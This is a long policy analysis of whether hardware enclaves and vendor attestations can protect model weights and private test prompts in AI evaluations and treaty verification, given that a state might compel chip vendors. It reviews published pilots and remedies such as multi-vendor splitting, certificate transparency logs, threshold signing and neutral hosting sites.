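Three published projects have done this kind of testing. The earliest, in 2024, involved Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined, a non-profit. OpenMined writes PySyft, software for running agreed code on data that its owners keep private. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the procedure in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Each side published a fake version of its secret so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real secrets. Both sides then read and approved the code. The enclave received the real model and questions, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

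For its "real" secrets, the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's tests. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The pilot therefore mainly tested how two organisations agree on a computation, and did not test the hardware's security.

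The machine was a Microsoft server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. Trask and colleagues write that their model doesn't require trust in the cloud provider, because a separate service checks the attestation. But Microsoft ran one of the two checking services and NVIDIA ran the other. The team notes that another trusted party could do the checking instead.

Two pilots in 2026 used real secrets. On 27 August Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, a non-profit that studies how to audit AI, used reserve questions from a safety benchmark called AILuminate. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a foreign public body, then tested the American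 developer's model with its own prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pilot ran on Google's cloud, with an Intel TDX processor and a single H100. The scheme lets each side hide parts of its code. The enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google's model could not run on open-source components alone without a lot of extra engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code, which AVERI knew and accepted. The paper gives no scores for Gemini. It finds that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle to such tests than computing costs.

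Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider and a hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the enclave, so a user who thinks collusion unlikely can be very confident in its security. In these pilots, however, Google was the developer, the cloud operator and the company whose service signed and verified the attestation. Google might have been able to read Singapore's prompts by having its own service return a false verdict, without any help from Intel. They acknowledge that this arrangement requires more trust in Google, and list it as something to improve. They also acknowledge that, although the source code is open, outsiders cannot exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, because the build uses private signing keys.

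The paper also argues that nobody can use the vendor's own firmware to target a particular victim, because the firmware is identical for every user. This is true of an operator acting alone, but a vendor under a secret order could sign a separate build for one machine.

The third project, a laboratory prototype, deals better with model substitution. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a safety audit inside an enclave, which published a signed record linking the result to a hash of the weights, the audit code and the questions in a public log. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the software checks the weights against the log before the model answers, and the customer receives an attestation that links the reply to the audited model. A developer could no longer pass the audit with one model and sell another, at least to customers who use the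 attested service.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no graphics processors, so the researchers used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and compressed it further. They tested it on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while a less compressed version on an NVIDIA processor produced 202 a second at $0.12 per 100,000. The prototype's model was also less accurate, correctly answering 51.4 percent of the questions in a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the less compressed version. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with graphics processors to be far cheaper.

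They considered attackers who intercept traffic, control the host or have physical access to the machine, but users must trust the hardware vendor, here Amazon. They note that repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware would let a relying party choose which attestation to believe, though each extra enclave is another place the secrets could leak from.

| Pilot | Model and tests | Chips and cloud | Who checked the attestation | State compulsion in the threat model |
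|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | Public stand-ins for both | AMD and NVIDIA, on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft and NVIDIA | No |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Public model and benchmarks | Amazon for both | Anyone, with Amazon's public key | No |
| AVERI and Singapore, 2026 | Google's private model, private prompts | Intel and NVIDIA, on Google's cloud | Google | No |

The pilots could reasonably leave out the state, because Singapore's worry was that its prompts would end up in Google's training data and spoil later tests, and American intelligence has no obvious use for those prompts. But in Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) recommend the method for highly sensitive evaluations, including those by government bodies, and write that it allows testing "without compromising data sovereignty or security".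 The pilots provide no evidence for this when the sensitive material is something the US government wants.

Designs for other public bodies have the same gap. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists six threats to a funding agency that uses AI to score applications, including a cloud operator who reads the model or the scoring rules. The paper notes that the strength of the evidence depends on trust in the hardware vendor's attestation system, but none of the six threats is a vendor acting under government orders.

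The US government also has an interest in the method being trusted. NIST is working with OpenMined to run confidential evaluations with PySyft, and a proven forgery would damage that programme. But the officials who run the programme may not be the ones who decide whether to compel a vendor.

### A foreign developer puts its weights in an American enclave

The danger is much greater when the developer is outside American jurisdiction. Such a developer might still want to use an American enclave, because some tests need more than the model's answers. Evaluators may want to record a model's internal activity, alter it and watch what changes, or read the exact probability of each word. Trask and colleagues say that many evaluators need direct access to weights for such work and that most struggle to get it.

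With the enclave, the United States could try secretly ordering an American cloud operator to attack a machine in the operator's own building. Otherwise, the United States would have to break into the developer's network or recruit an employee, and either could fail or cause a diplomatic dispute.

How much the enclave changes the risk to a developer's weights depends on where they already are. If the developer publishes them, there is nothing to steal. If it already serves its model from an ordinary American cloud, the operator can probably reach the weights today, and an enclave would make that harder. A developer that has kept a strong model entirely on its own machines in its own country would take on a new risk by using the enclave.

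Keeping a test short does little to protect the weights from theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, so a thief who obtains the decryption key during a one-day test can take the whole model, just as they could during a year of hosting.

Washington would also have to want the model badly enough to risk an American company's reputation. It has little reason to steal a model weaker than those American companies already sell, and if it only wants to know what a foreign product can do, it can become a customer. But the owner of a military model, or of an unreleased one that outperforms American models, would be unwise to rely on present attestations.

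The US government would gain little by falsifying such a test, because it could publish an unfavourable evaluation of its own. CAISI did so in September 2025 for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone could download.

### Rival developers pool models or data

Two competing developers might want to compare their models' dangerous abilities, or combine records of attacks on their systems, without showing each other the details. Trask and colleagues illustrate the principle with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each sends their balance to an enclave running a program they have both read. The program reports who is richer and deletes the balances. Developers could use the same method to learn whether both of their models score below an agreed danger level.

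If both developers are American, the enclave gives Washington almost nothing it could not get by asking each company. Present attestations are then a good fit, because the threat to each developer is its rival. The developers still need a cloud operator that neither of them controls, and it is hard to find one without a stake in the outcome. Google develops its own models, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic.

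When an American and a foreign developer both put secrets into the enclave, the foreign company risks more, because only its secrets are otherwise hard for the US government to reach. It may also fear that the government would pass them to its American competitor. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022 forbids American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets in order to give American companies a competitive advantage. But the order permits collecting them to protect national security, a justification the government could easily give for collecting secrets about an advanced AI model, and a later president can change the order.

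If neither developer is American, a single US order could expose both companies' secrets to the US government. Their own governments would have less influence over the vendor than Washington has, and might never learn of the exposure. A French and a Korean company, for example, would do better to keep their weights separate and share only the results of tests that each runs at home.

The shared answer could be false even if no government intervenes. The millionaires' program compares whatever figures it receives, so a developer can submit a false score. To prevent this, the enclave has to run the test on the weights themselves, so both companies must put their most valuable secret inside it. Making the answer more reliable therefore exposes a foreign developer further to American law.

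### A treaty body checks computing in the United States

Suppose several states agree not to train models above a certain size, or to test every large model before release, and a treaty body must check whether the United States complies. American chips in American data centres sign records of what they have computed, so the United States can give orders to the companies that vouch for those records. If the records are false, the other members hold back while the United States does not, and they may find out only when it has a decisive lead.

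*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a state declares happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. Attestation can help with the first three, but a chip that was never enrolled in the scheme produces no records to check.

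A hidden data centre is an obvious alternative to forging attestations. It is probably the harder option for a large violation, because thousands of AI chips use a lot of electricity, and satellites and intelligence agencies look for such sites. Better detection of hidden sites would make false attestations more attractive, because a state could cheat in a data centre that inspectors already knew about.

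By contrast, when the treaty body checks a Chinese data centre full of American chips, Washington has no reason to help China pass. Beijing would worry that the chips could leak its models to the United States, or that the United States would fabricate evidence of a violation.

### Whom the verification proposals trust

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published a working paper on hardware-enabled governance that looked for technical controls that would let companies export AI chips otherwise restricted by American rules. Ansari reports their observation that the H100 already counts its own calculations, and that a licence could set a maximum. This scheme enforces American rules on foreign buyers, so it treats the vendor's home state as the trusted party. A treaty partner that needs evidence about the United States cannot make that assumption.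 Ansari also considers the adapted counters the weakest available design against a determined opponent, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them.

Kulp also co-wrote the 2025 study with Baker, which makes the opposite assumption. Baker and colleagues plan for cases in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users "may all collude" as part of a coordinated government effort. A large share of the computer security experts they interviewed said such collusion differed from the threats they usually consider, which may explain why the pilots ignored it.

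Baker and colleagues propose six independent layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think the chip features could eventually give the most precise evidence, but inspectors would first have to check the vendor's designs against samples of real chips and probably take over the vendor's authority to approve firmware. They expect that without a major effort, the features will have flaws that nobody can repair. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre processors shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

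Some human safeguards are less useful against compelled signing than against altered hardware. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker's team that many people would by default know about a change to a chip's design, and that it would need several layers of approval. Issuing a false device certificate might involve only a handful of people. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to catch China cheating, and on China to catch the United States. That is sensible if both are able and willing to expose each other, but the country would be trusting two rivals not to make a private deal.

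Their working paper draws on existing literature and 18 interviews, and they acknowledge that many of the technologies do not yet exist. Its threat model is still the right one for a treaty, because a state that would break an agreement this important would not hesitate to give orders to a chip company.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about both politics and technology. Its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the ideal as a scheme that shows one party that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make this possible. The pilots have the same aim but assume that the signer is neutral. Under the 2025 paper's pessimistic assumptions, a signature from the inspected state's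 own vendor would provide little assurance.

Other proposals would make the hardware itself the neutral party. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), inspectors whom all the major powers trust would be ideal but are extremely difficult to find or create, so mechanisms added to AI chips could play that role. The powers would then have to trust whoever designs the mechanisms and holds their keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls for early work on data centres that all sides trust, and warns that most verification methods need years of research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) assumes that no processor is trusted by all sides. It offers raw evidence of how a cluster used its chips and leaves judging compliance to later steps.

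The feasibility studies of 2026 focus on what engineers can build and address the vendor's home state less directly. Ansari's first study rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a reliable way to count calculations inside a chip and another 4 years to deploy it widely, or about 5.5 to 8 years in total. He warns that the opportunity may close sooner, because the plan depends on nearly all advanced chips being made in a few places. That concentration lets the United States and its allies install the mechanism, but it also gives everyone else a reason to distrust it.

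Ansari's second study, *Beyond Training* (2026), rates 20 ways to govern models in use. Fifteen rest on technology that major providers already operate commercially, but none was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are his own judgements, though a second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. The study considers four kinds of adversary: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and anyone who retrains it. It leaves out the chip vendor, so it covers a state that subverts attestation as an operator but not one that does so through the vendor. Ansari suggests that states could agree to set up shared certification authorities.

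### Where present attestations are enough

The judgements below apply to attestations vendors issue now, on machines with current firmware. Commercial secrets are secrets whose loss would cost a company a lot of money, such as the weights of a leading model. Treaty compliance needs evidence that remains reliable even if the US government wants to mislead the other members. An attestation cannot provide this by itself if its signer must obey that government.

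| Arrangement | Main risk | Party harmed | Enough for routine testing | Enough for commercial secrets | Enough for treaty compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign evaluator tests an American model | Washington reads sensitive tests, or the developer submits a different model | The evaluator and those who rely on its verdict | Yes, if the evaluator checks the attestation itself | Yes for the weights; no for tests that draw on classified material | No |
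| Foreign developer's weights in an American enclave | Permanent theft of the weights | The developer | Yes, if the weights are public or already on an American cloud | No for a strong model kept at home until now | No |
| Rivals pool models or data | One order exposes both sides' secrets | The foreign rival, or both if neither is American | Yes for single scores and small datasets | Yes if both are American and neither controls the cloud; otherwise no | No |
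| Treaty body checks American computing | False evidence of compliance | The other treaty members | Yes for trial inspections | Yes, to keep American companies' secrets from the inspectors | No |

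## Ways to avoid depending on one state's companies

A relying party that does not want to depend on American companies can buy its chips in another country, require several vendors to agree, make secret signing hard to hide, or take control of the machines. With these remedies, a deception would need more accomplices or leave more evidence. Some also create new ways for weights to leak or give another state the power to cut off service.

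### Buying the chip in another country

China has the most developed alternative to Intel and AMD. Hygon, a Beijing company whose largest shareholder is the supercomputer maker Sugon, sells server processors that run the same software as theirs. AMD licensed its first Zen processor design for the Chinese market in 2016, when China wanted a home-grown processor and AMD needed cash (Cutress and Wilson, 2020, *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU*). That generation already had an early form of AMD's encrypted virtual machines. According to *AMD处理器ZEN一代之国产化海光*, a weak source because it is a set of personal notes (in Chinese), Hygon's version replaces the usual cryptography with SM2, SM3 and SM4, the Chinese national standards for signatures, hashes and encryption.

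The Chinese chipmaker Hygon certifies its own chips' keys, so a US order to AMD would not produce a false Hygon certificate. The Chinese government could obtain one, however, because China's intelligence law obliges every organisation to assist the state. Hygon chips are therefore a clear improvement for a Chinese ministry, but a French or Brazilian institute using them would still be exposed to a foreign government.

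Hygon's enclaves are also harder for outsiders to assess. AMD introduced its current design, SEV-SNP, in 2020, according to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a paper on joint computing by parties who distrust each other. According to the Chinese notes, further licences from AMD became difficult to get after the United States put Hygon on the Entity List in 2019, so Hygon presumably had to develop its own protection against the attacks that SEV-SNP addresses. A later Hygon chip resembles AMD's Zen 4 processors in its memory and interface support, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's new Hygon CPU spotted with 64 Zen cores*, though Hygon has probably just adopted similar packaging. If the two product lines still share old parts, they may also share old flaws.

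Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture lets Arm's licensees certify their own device keys, so the signer could be Japanese or European. Fujitsu, for example, has announced Monaka, an Arm-based server processor planned for 2027 that supports these enclaves. Ansari regards the architecture as an edge case for AI governance, perhaps useful for monitoring models on small devices but unlikely to help soon with training in data centres. That seems right for training on thousands of chips, but too pessimistic for testing a model on one server, where the central processor mainly has to protect the program and its link to the graphics processor.

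RISC-V, an open specification of the commands a processor accepts, goes further because anyone can use it without a licence. The foundation that maintains it moved its legal seat from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members worried about American trade restrictions. Researchers have built open enclave designs on RISC-V, including Keystone and ACE, both of which appear in the survey *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025). Anyone can inspect the code that isolates these enclaves, but a company still has to manufacture the chip, put a secret key in it and certify that key. No company is known to sell RISC-V server processors with enclaves in volume.

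Changing vendor also makes more work for whoever checks the attestations. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues explain that each new platform needs its own checking code, and that a bug in one platform's code can compromise the checks for all the others. Operators of checking services therefore have a reason to ignore small vendors. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues' system runs each vendor's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a bug can do. For AMD reports, the sandbox added less than 3 milliseconds when the machine accelerated the cryptography.

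A large model running with any of these processors would still depend on NVIDIA. If the United States obtained a false certificate for a graphics processor, an uncompromised Fujitsu or Hygon processor would accept the fake device and send it the weights. The United States could also block production of a new processor, because most chip design software comes from companies with large American operations and the US rule on foreign-made chips covers factories that use American equipment. A foreign chip therefore protects best against the old vendor secretly helping the US government and least against an open embargo.

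### Signal's three-way split

The messaging service Signal lets users recover their account data with a short PIN. Anyone who held the encrypted backup could try every PIN, so an enclave limits the number of guesses and deletes the secret when they run out. Signal's early version relied on Intel alone. A 2020 blog post, *Does Signal's Secure Value Recovery really work*, raised the possibility that the US government could make Intel sign keys for a malicious enclave, which would then join the group of enclaves that copied users' secrets to one another. The post notes that its writer is not an expert on SGX, but the scenario closely matches compelled signing.

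SVR3, the third version of Signal's key recovery system, splits the secret between enclaves from three makers (Connell, Fang and colleagues, *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, 2024). One part goes to Intel enclaves in Microsoft's cloud, another to AMD enclaves in Google's, and the third to Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The phone checks each enclave's attestation, sends all three a request derived from the PIN, and combines their replies itself, so the enclaves never learn whether the PIN was right. An attacker who has broken into two of the three still gets only the ordinary number of guesses, but one who has broken into all three can try PINs without limit.

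The servers cost $0.0025 per user per year, or about $1.25 million a year for the 500 million users the system can hold. Recovery takes about a third of a second. Signal had rolled out only part of SVR3 to millions of users when the paper appeared. In July 2025 it was still adding enclaves for the previous version, according to *Releases*, Signal's notes on software updates.

All three enclave groups must also be running for a user to recover anything. Signal accepts this in the code's documentation: "We'll happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one". This policy suits a backup, because most users still have a copy on their phones, but a treaty body would be less willing to lose its evidence whenever one vendor stopped cooperating.

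Connell and colleagues chose different enclave makers for SVR3 because reliable independent organisations are expensive and hard to find. They assume that an attacker is unlikely to find flaws in all three systems before the user's key changes. But Intel, AMD and Amazon are all American, as are the three clouds, so the US government could issue orders to all of them instead of looking for flaws. This would take more lawyers and insiders than an order to Intel alone, and any of the companies might fight it, but no part of the secret is outside American jurisdiction.

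### The arithmetic of a second vendor

Suppose that two vendors each have an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised. An evaluator runs the same test in both vendors' enclaves and accepts the result only if they agree. A false result is accepted only if both vendors are compromised, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. But the developer has copied its weights into both enclaves, and a thief needs access to only one, so the probability of a leak is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent.

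If there is also a 3 percent chance that one government compels both vendors, the probability of a false result rises from 0.25 percent to 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0025, or about 3.2 percent. That is roughly 13 times as high.

| Arrangement | False result accepted | Weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor, 5 percent chance of compromise | 5% | 5% |
| The same, plus a 3 percent chance of a government order | 7.9% | 7.9% |
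| Two independent vendors | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two vendors, plus a 3 percent chance that one government compels both | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| Two vendors in rival states, each with its own 3 percent chance of an order | 0.6% | 15.1% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any small numbers. Duplication improves integrity but harms confidentiality. A second American vendor still cuts the chance of a false result from 7.9 to 3.2 percent. A third would cut it only to about 3.0 percent, because the chance that the government orders all the vendors together sets a floor. SVR3 has the same floor for the secrecy of users' backups. Only a vendor outside that government's reach can lower the floor. A Hygon enclave therefore has some value to a third country that would never trust Hygon alone, because the two states would have to conspire to deceive that country.

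Even without government orders, it is optimistic to assume that Intel's and AMD's enclaves would fail independently. The interposer attacks of October 2025 broke both through the same weakness in memory encryption, according to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*. A shared flaw raises the chance that both fail together, just as a shared government order would.

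The evaluator also has to decide what counts as agreement. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the same model can give slightly different answers. Comparing final scores with a small tolerance would usually work, though it leaves room for small falsifications. The developer or evaluator also has to pay for two runs. For a model with public weights, that is nearly the only drawback because the weights can't leak, so two-vendor confirmation is an easy improvement. For secret weights, the developer would take on more risk to improve someone else's evidence.

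### Dividing a model instead of copying it

SVR3 avoids the trade-off because no enclave holds the whole secret. Model weights are harder to divide because the enclaves must compute with them. Splitting the decryption key among enclaves from several makers would protect the weights on disk, but the enclave that runs the model would still have to assemble the key and decrypt all the weights.

A developer could put the first half of the model's layers in one vendor's enclave and the rest in another's. For each token, the first enclave would send the second its intermediate values, which take up only about 16 kilobytes if they are 8,192 two-byte numbers. The delay matters more, since a 20-millisecond round trip between data centres would add 20 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. A thief who broke into one enclave would get half the weights, and could probably rebuild the rest for less than the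 cost of training from scratch. The split would also do little to protect the test data, because a skilled attacker might reconstruct the evaluator's questions from the values in either enclave.

Cryptographers can hide all the weights from both enclaves, but the enclaves must then communicate much more. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a table of weights *W* by a list of numbers *x*. The developer picks a random table *A* and sets *B* = *W* − *A*, so that each table on its own is random noise. One enclave computes *Ax*, the other computes *Bx*, and the sum of the two is *Wx*. But an enclave with enough pairs of *x* and *Wx* could solve for *W*, so *x* must also be split, into *u* + *v*. The product is then *Au* + *Av* + *Bu* + *Bv*. If the first enclave holds *A* and *u* and the second holds *B* and *v*, they must exchange disguised numbers to compute *Av* and *Bu*. The model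 also applies other functions between multiplications, and each of these takes several more rounds of messages.

PUMA, a system presented in 2023, divides this kind of computation among three servers. It needed about five minutes to produce one token from LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, whereas one graphics processor normally produces many tokens a second from a model of that size. Later systems are faster but still far too slow for a leading model. Rival developers could use the method today for small tasks, such as comparing two secret test scores, without enclaves.

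### Publishing every certificate

Websites had a similar problem with false certificates. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, and someone used the resulting false Google certificates to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that anyone can read and from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Since 2018 Chrome has required proof that new certificates are in the logs. The logs helped Google discover in 2015 that Symantec, another certifying company, had issued certificates for google.com without permission.

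Intel, AMD and NVIDIA could record their device certificates in public logs, as is done for website certificates, and relying parties could reject any certificate that was missing. A state would then have to publish a false certificate permanently to use it. A vendor might welcome this, because it could tell a court that obeying a secret order would reveal the order. But publication only helps if somebody recognises the false entry. Google could recognise false certificates for its websites because it knew which ones it had requested, but an invented chip has no owner to check the log. Cloud operators could claim the entries for their own chips, and auditors could compare the rest with the vendor's sales. If a false certificate reused a real chip's identifier, the chip's owner would notice a second key listed under it.

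The log would be large but manageable. Since AMD certifies each chip separately at each firmware level, ten million chips with ten firmware versions each would produce 100 million entries. The web's certificate logs already hold billions. Publishing hashes of the chip identifiers would hide some of what the log reveals about who owns which chips.

A state could also order the log's operator to show its target a doctored copy. To prevent this, organisations in several countries can each sign a hash of the log's current state, and relying parties can require the signed hashes to match. The remaining gap is that if a vendor keeps a copy of a real chip's secret, as Intel does, the state can use it to forge reports under a certificate that has been in the log since the chip was new.

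Relying parties can start checking for false certificates without the vendors' help. If they save every certificate they receive and pool the copies, two different keys for the same chip and firmware level will eventually show up. They would still miss a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist if only one of them ever saw it.

### Apple's log for Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a public log of the software for its Private Cloud Compute service, which it launched in 2024 to answer requests too large for an iPhone's own AI models. Apple adds a measurement of every production version to the log, and a user's device sends its request only to servers whose attested software matches an entry. Apple promised to release the software itself within 90 days so that researchers could inspect it, and offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws.

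If the US government made Apple run a version of its software that copied out users' requests, Apple would have to log that version's hash, and researchers could later reverse-engineer the published software. This blocks a secret change as long as someone studies the release, and it shows that a log can work for a service with many millions of users.

Apple's software log does not block a false device certificate. Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, owns the servers and operates the log. A state with a falsely certified key could report the measurement of a logged version while running something else. To reduce this risk, Apple has an outside observer monitor how new servers get their certificates. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, so Apple cannot easily send a chosen person to an impostor server. An evaluator or developer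 cannot hide this way because it has to arrange the test with the operator beforehand.

Intel publishes the source code of its main TDX module, and AMD has published code for its SEV firmware. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* notes that recent policy work, including advice from national cybersecurity agencies, treats open firmware and standard attestation protocols as prerequisites for independent checking. Relying parties could use both to maintain a shared list of approved firmware hashes. The list could not cover microcode, because attestation reports contain no hash of it.

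### Requiring signatures from several countries

Outside co-signing can prevent bad signatures, whereas a log exposes them after the event. The vendor signs a firmware version, and a laboratory in another country examines and co-signs it. A relying party that rejects firmware without both signatures is safe from a secret version that only the vendor has approved, as long as the attestation report contains the firmware's hash. Building the rule into the chip would be stronger, because the chip would then refuse to run firmware that lacks either signature.

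The laboratory would need access to the vendor's source code and staff skilled enough to find a flaw that was deliberately made hard to notice. Each review also delays security fixes, as French officials found with cloud updates. Device certificates need a different kind of co-signer, who watches the factory record each chip's public key and then signs the list. The observer for Apple's servers is the closest example in use. The large chip vendors have nothing equivalent that outsiders can check.

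States could also divide a signing key. In a threshold signature scheme, several parties generate a key together so that none of them ever holds all of it, and a chosen number must take part in each signature. If five states each held a share and any three could sign, a state would need two partners to forge a certificate, and any three states could block new certificates and firmware fixes by refusing to sign. If all five had to sign, forgery would require all of them, but any one state could block new certificates and fixes. The scheme therefore moves some of the power to cut off service from the vendor's home state to the group.

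The internet's naming system is a partial precedent for sharing control across countries. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates it, keeps the system's top signing key at two sites. At least three of seven volunteers from around the world normally have to take part before the hardware at either site will sign, and ICANN broadcasts the signing ceremony. But both sites are in the United States, and the hardware there holds complete copies of the key. Foreign volunteers would notice an irregular ceremony, but they could not stop a government that seized the equipment and found a way to use it.

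A divided key for AI chips would also have to cover revocation lists and tables of acceptable firmware, or the vendor could still use those to mislead a customer. It would not help if the vendor kept copies of per-chip secrets. Ansari found no prototype for a related idea, in which several governments must approve a large training run before it starts, and rated it speculative. The unsolved problems he lists are how to manage the keys, whom to choose as signatories and what to do when a signatory fails to respond. A vendor could adopt divided signing sooner than governments could agree on approving training runs, because the cryptography for signing is mature, but Intel or AMD would first have to give up sole control of the key on which its business depends.

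### OpenTitan and Caliptra

A chip's root of trust is the small part that starts first, checks the firmware and guards the keys. Two projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish complete designs for one. OpenTitan began at Google, and lowRISC, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, now manages it. Google announced in 2025 that Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, had started producing chips based on OpenTitan. Caliptra, founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a block for other companies to build into data-centre processors.

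Caliptra can require two signatures on its firmware, the vendor's and the owner's. On a chip that requires both, a European cloud operator could refuse to sign a version that an American vendor had altered under orders. But the owner's signature covers only Caliptra's firmware, and it would add no protection if the operator obeys the same government as the vendor.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, regard both projects as promising starting points for international use. They point out that commercial security features are often too weak for it, because vendors rush products to market and buyers cannot judge how secure a chip is. But suspicious states may not accept even an open design. Aarne and Petrie recall that the US National Security Agency was suspected of weakening two encryption standards, Dual_EC and the older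 DES. The agency's unexplained changes to DES later turned out to protect it from an attack that was not yet publicly known, although its keys were too short. Outsiders had the full design for more than a decade and could not tell whether the changes strengthened or weakened it. Aarne and Petrie therefore want designers from rival countries to justify each choice to one another.

An open root of trust does not prove that the factory built the chip to match the published design, and somebody still has to certify the device keys. The designs are free, but a vendor can add one only to a new generation of chips. Governments would also have to pay for a much deeper review than either project can afford alone.

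### Moving the machine

A relying party can avoid depending on a cloud operator by hosting the machine itself. The evaluation institute in the running example could buy a server, keep it in its own building and invite the developer's engineers to install the weights. No American operator could then fit an interposer to the memory or redirect the connection, and a false device certificate would be hard to use because the state would need access to the institute's network. But the developer would have to trust the institute and its government not to attack the server's memory.

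A neutral site spreads that risk. Estonia keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that gives the server room protections like those of an embassy. Two parties could put an evaluation server in a similar room in a third country, where staff from both sides would watch it and the treaty body or a local company would operate it. The operator should not be a subsidiary of an American cloud company, because the US government could pressure the parent company.

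Before the first test, both parties could record each chip's public key while the chip was in front of them. They would then accept only reports signed with those keys, so a false certificate from the vendor would be useless. This would not protect against altered firmware, hidden flaws or any secret the vendor kept. The United States could also still use export controls to refuse to supply the server or its updates.

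The neutral state has intelligence services too, and the Crypto AG case shows that a neutral address alone offers little assurance. Mixed guards and an agreement that lets either side inspect the room at any time are better protection. A small site would have a modest price. At about $30,000 per H100, a figure derived from one estimate of the cost of replacing millions of them, the eight processors in a typical AI server cost $240,000. The parties would also pay for the room, the staff and the rest of the machine. A site that served a leading model to the public would cost far more.

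### Opening chips chosen at random

Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body test about one in a thousand finished devices, taking some apart to compare them with the design. If someone has altered *n* chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 altered chips, that is 63 percent.

| Altered chips | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
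| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Random inspection is therefore good at catching a state that alters many chips to hide a large training run, but it protects weights poorly because a thief may need only one altered chip, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. They add that the body should distribute chips to customers at random so that nobody can steer an altered one to a chosen victim. Random selection helps most when the owner of the weights picks the chips from a large stock just before the test.

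Testing one in a thousand of 4 million H100s would destroy 4,000 chips, worth about $120 million, before any laboratory costs. The laboratory would also have to recognise an alteration among the 80 billion transistors of each chip, and its tests would not show whether the vendor had copied a key years earlier. Ansari rates visits to data centres as possible now, but he cites an auditing study whose strictest level, which includes destroying sample hardware to test it, is not yet feasible.

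### The instrument problem in nuclear inspections

Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector needs to measure a sealed container's radiation to confirm that it holds a nuclear warhead, but the host cannot let the inspector see the detailed measurement because it would reveal how the warhead works. The usual answer is an information barrier, an instrument that takes the full measurement and displays only a green or red light. The host fears that the inspector's instrument will record secrets, and the inspector fears that the host's instrument will show green whatever is in the container.

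The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments for nuclear arms inspections together from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Both projects used simple parts and joint designs, and looked at ways to let both sides examine the equipment. One method is to build several identical instruments and let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. The instrument that measured the warhead has to stay with the host, because it may contain secrets. A chip that has held a developer's weights raises the same problem.

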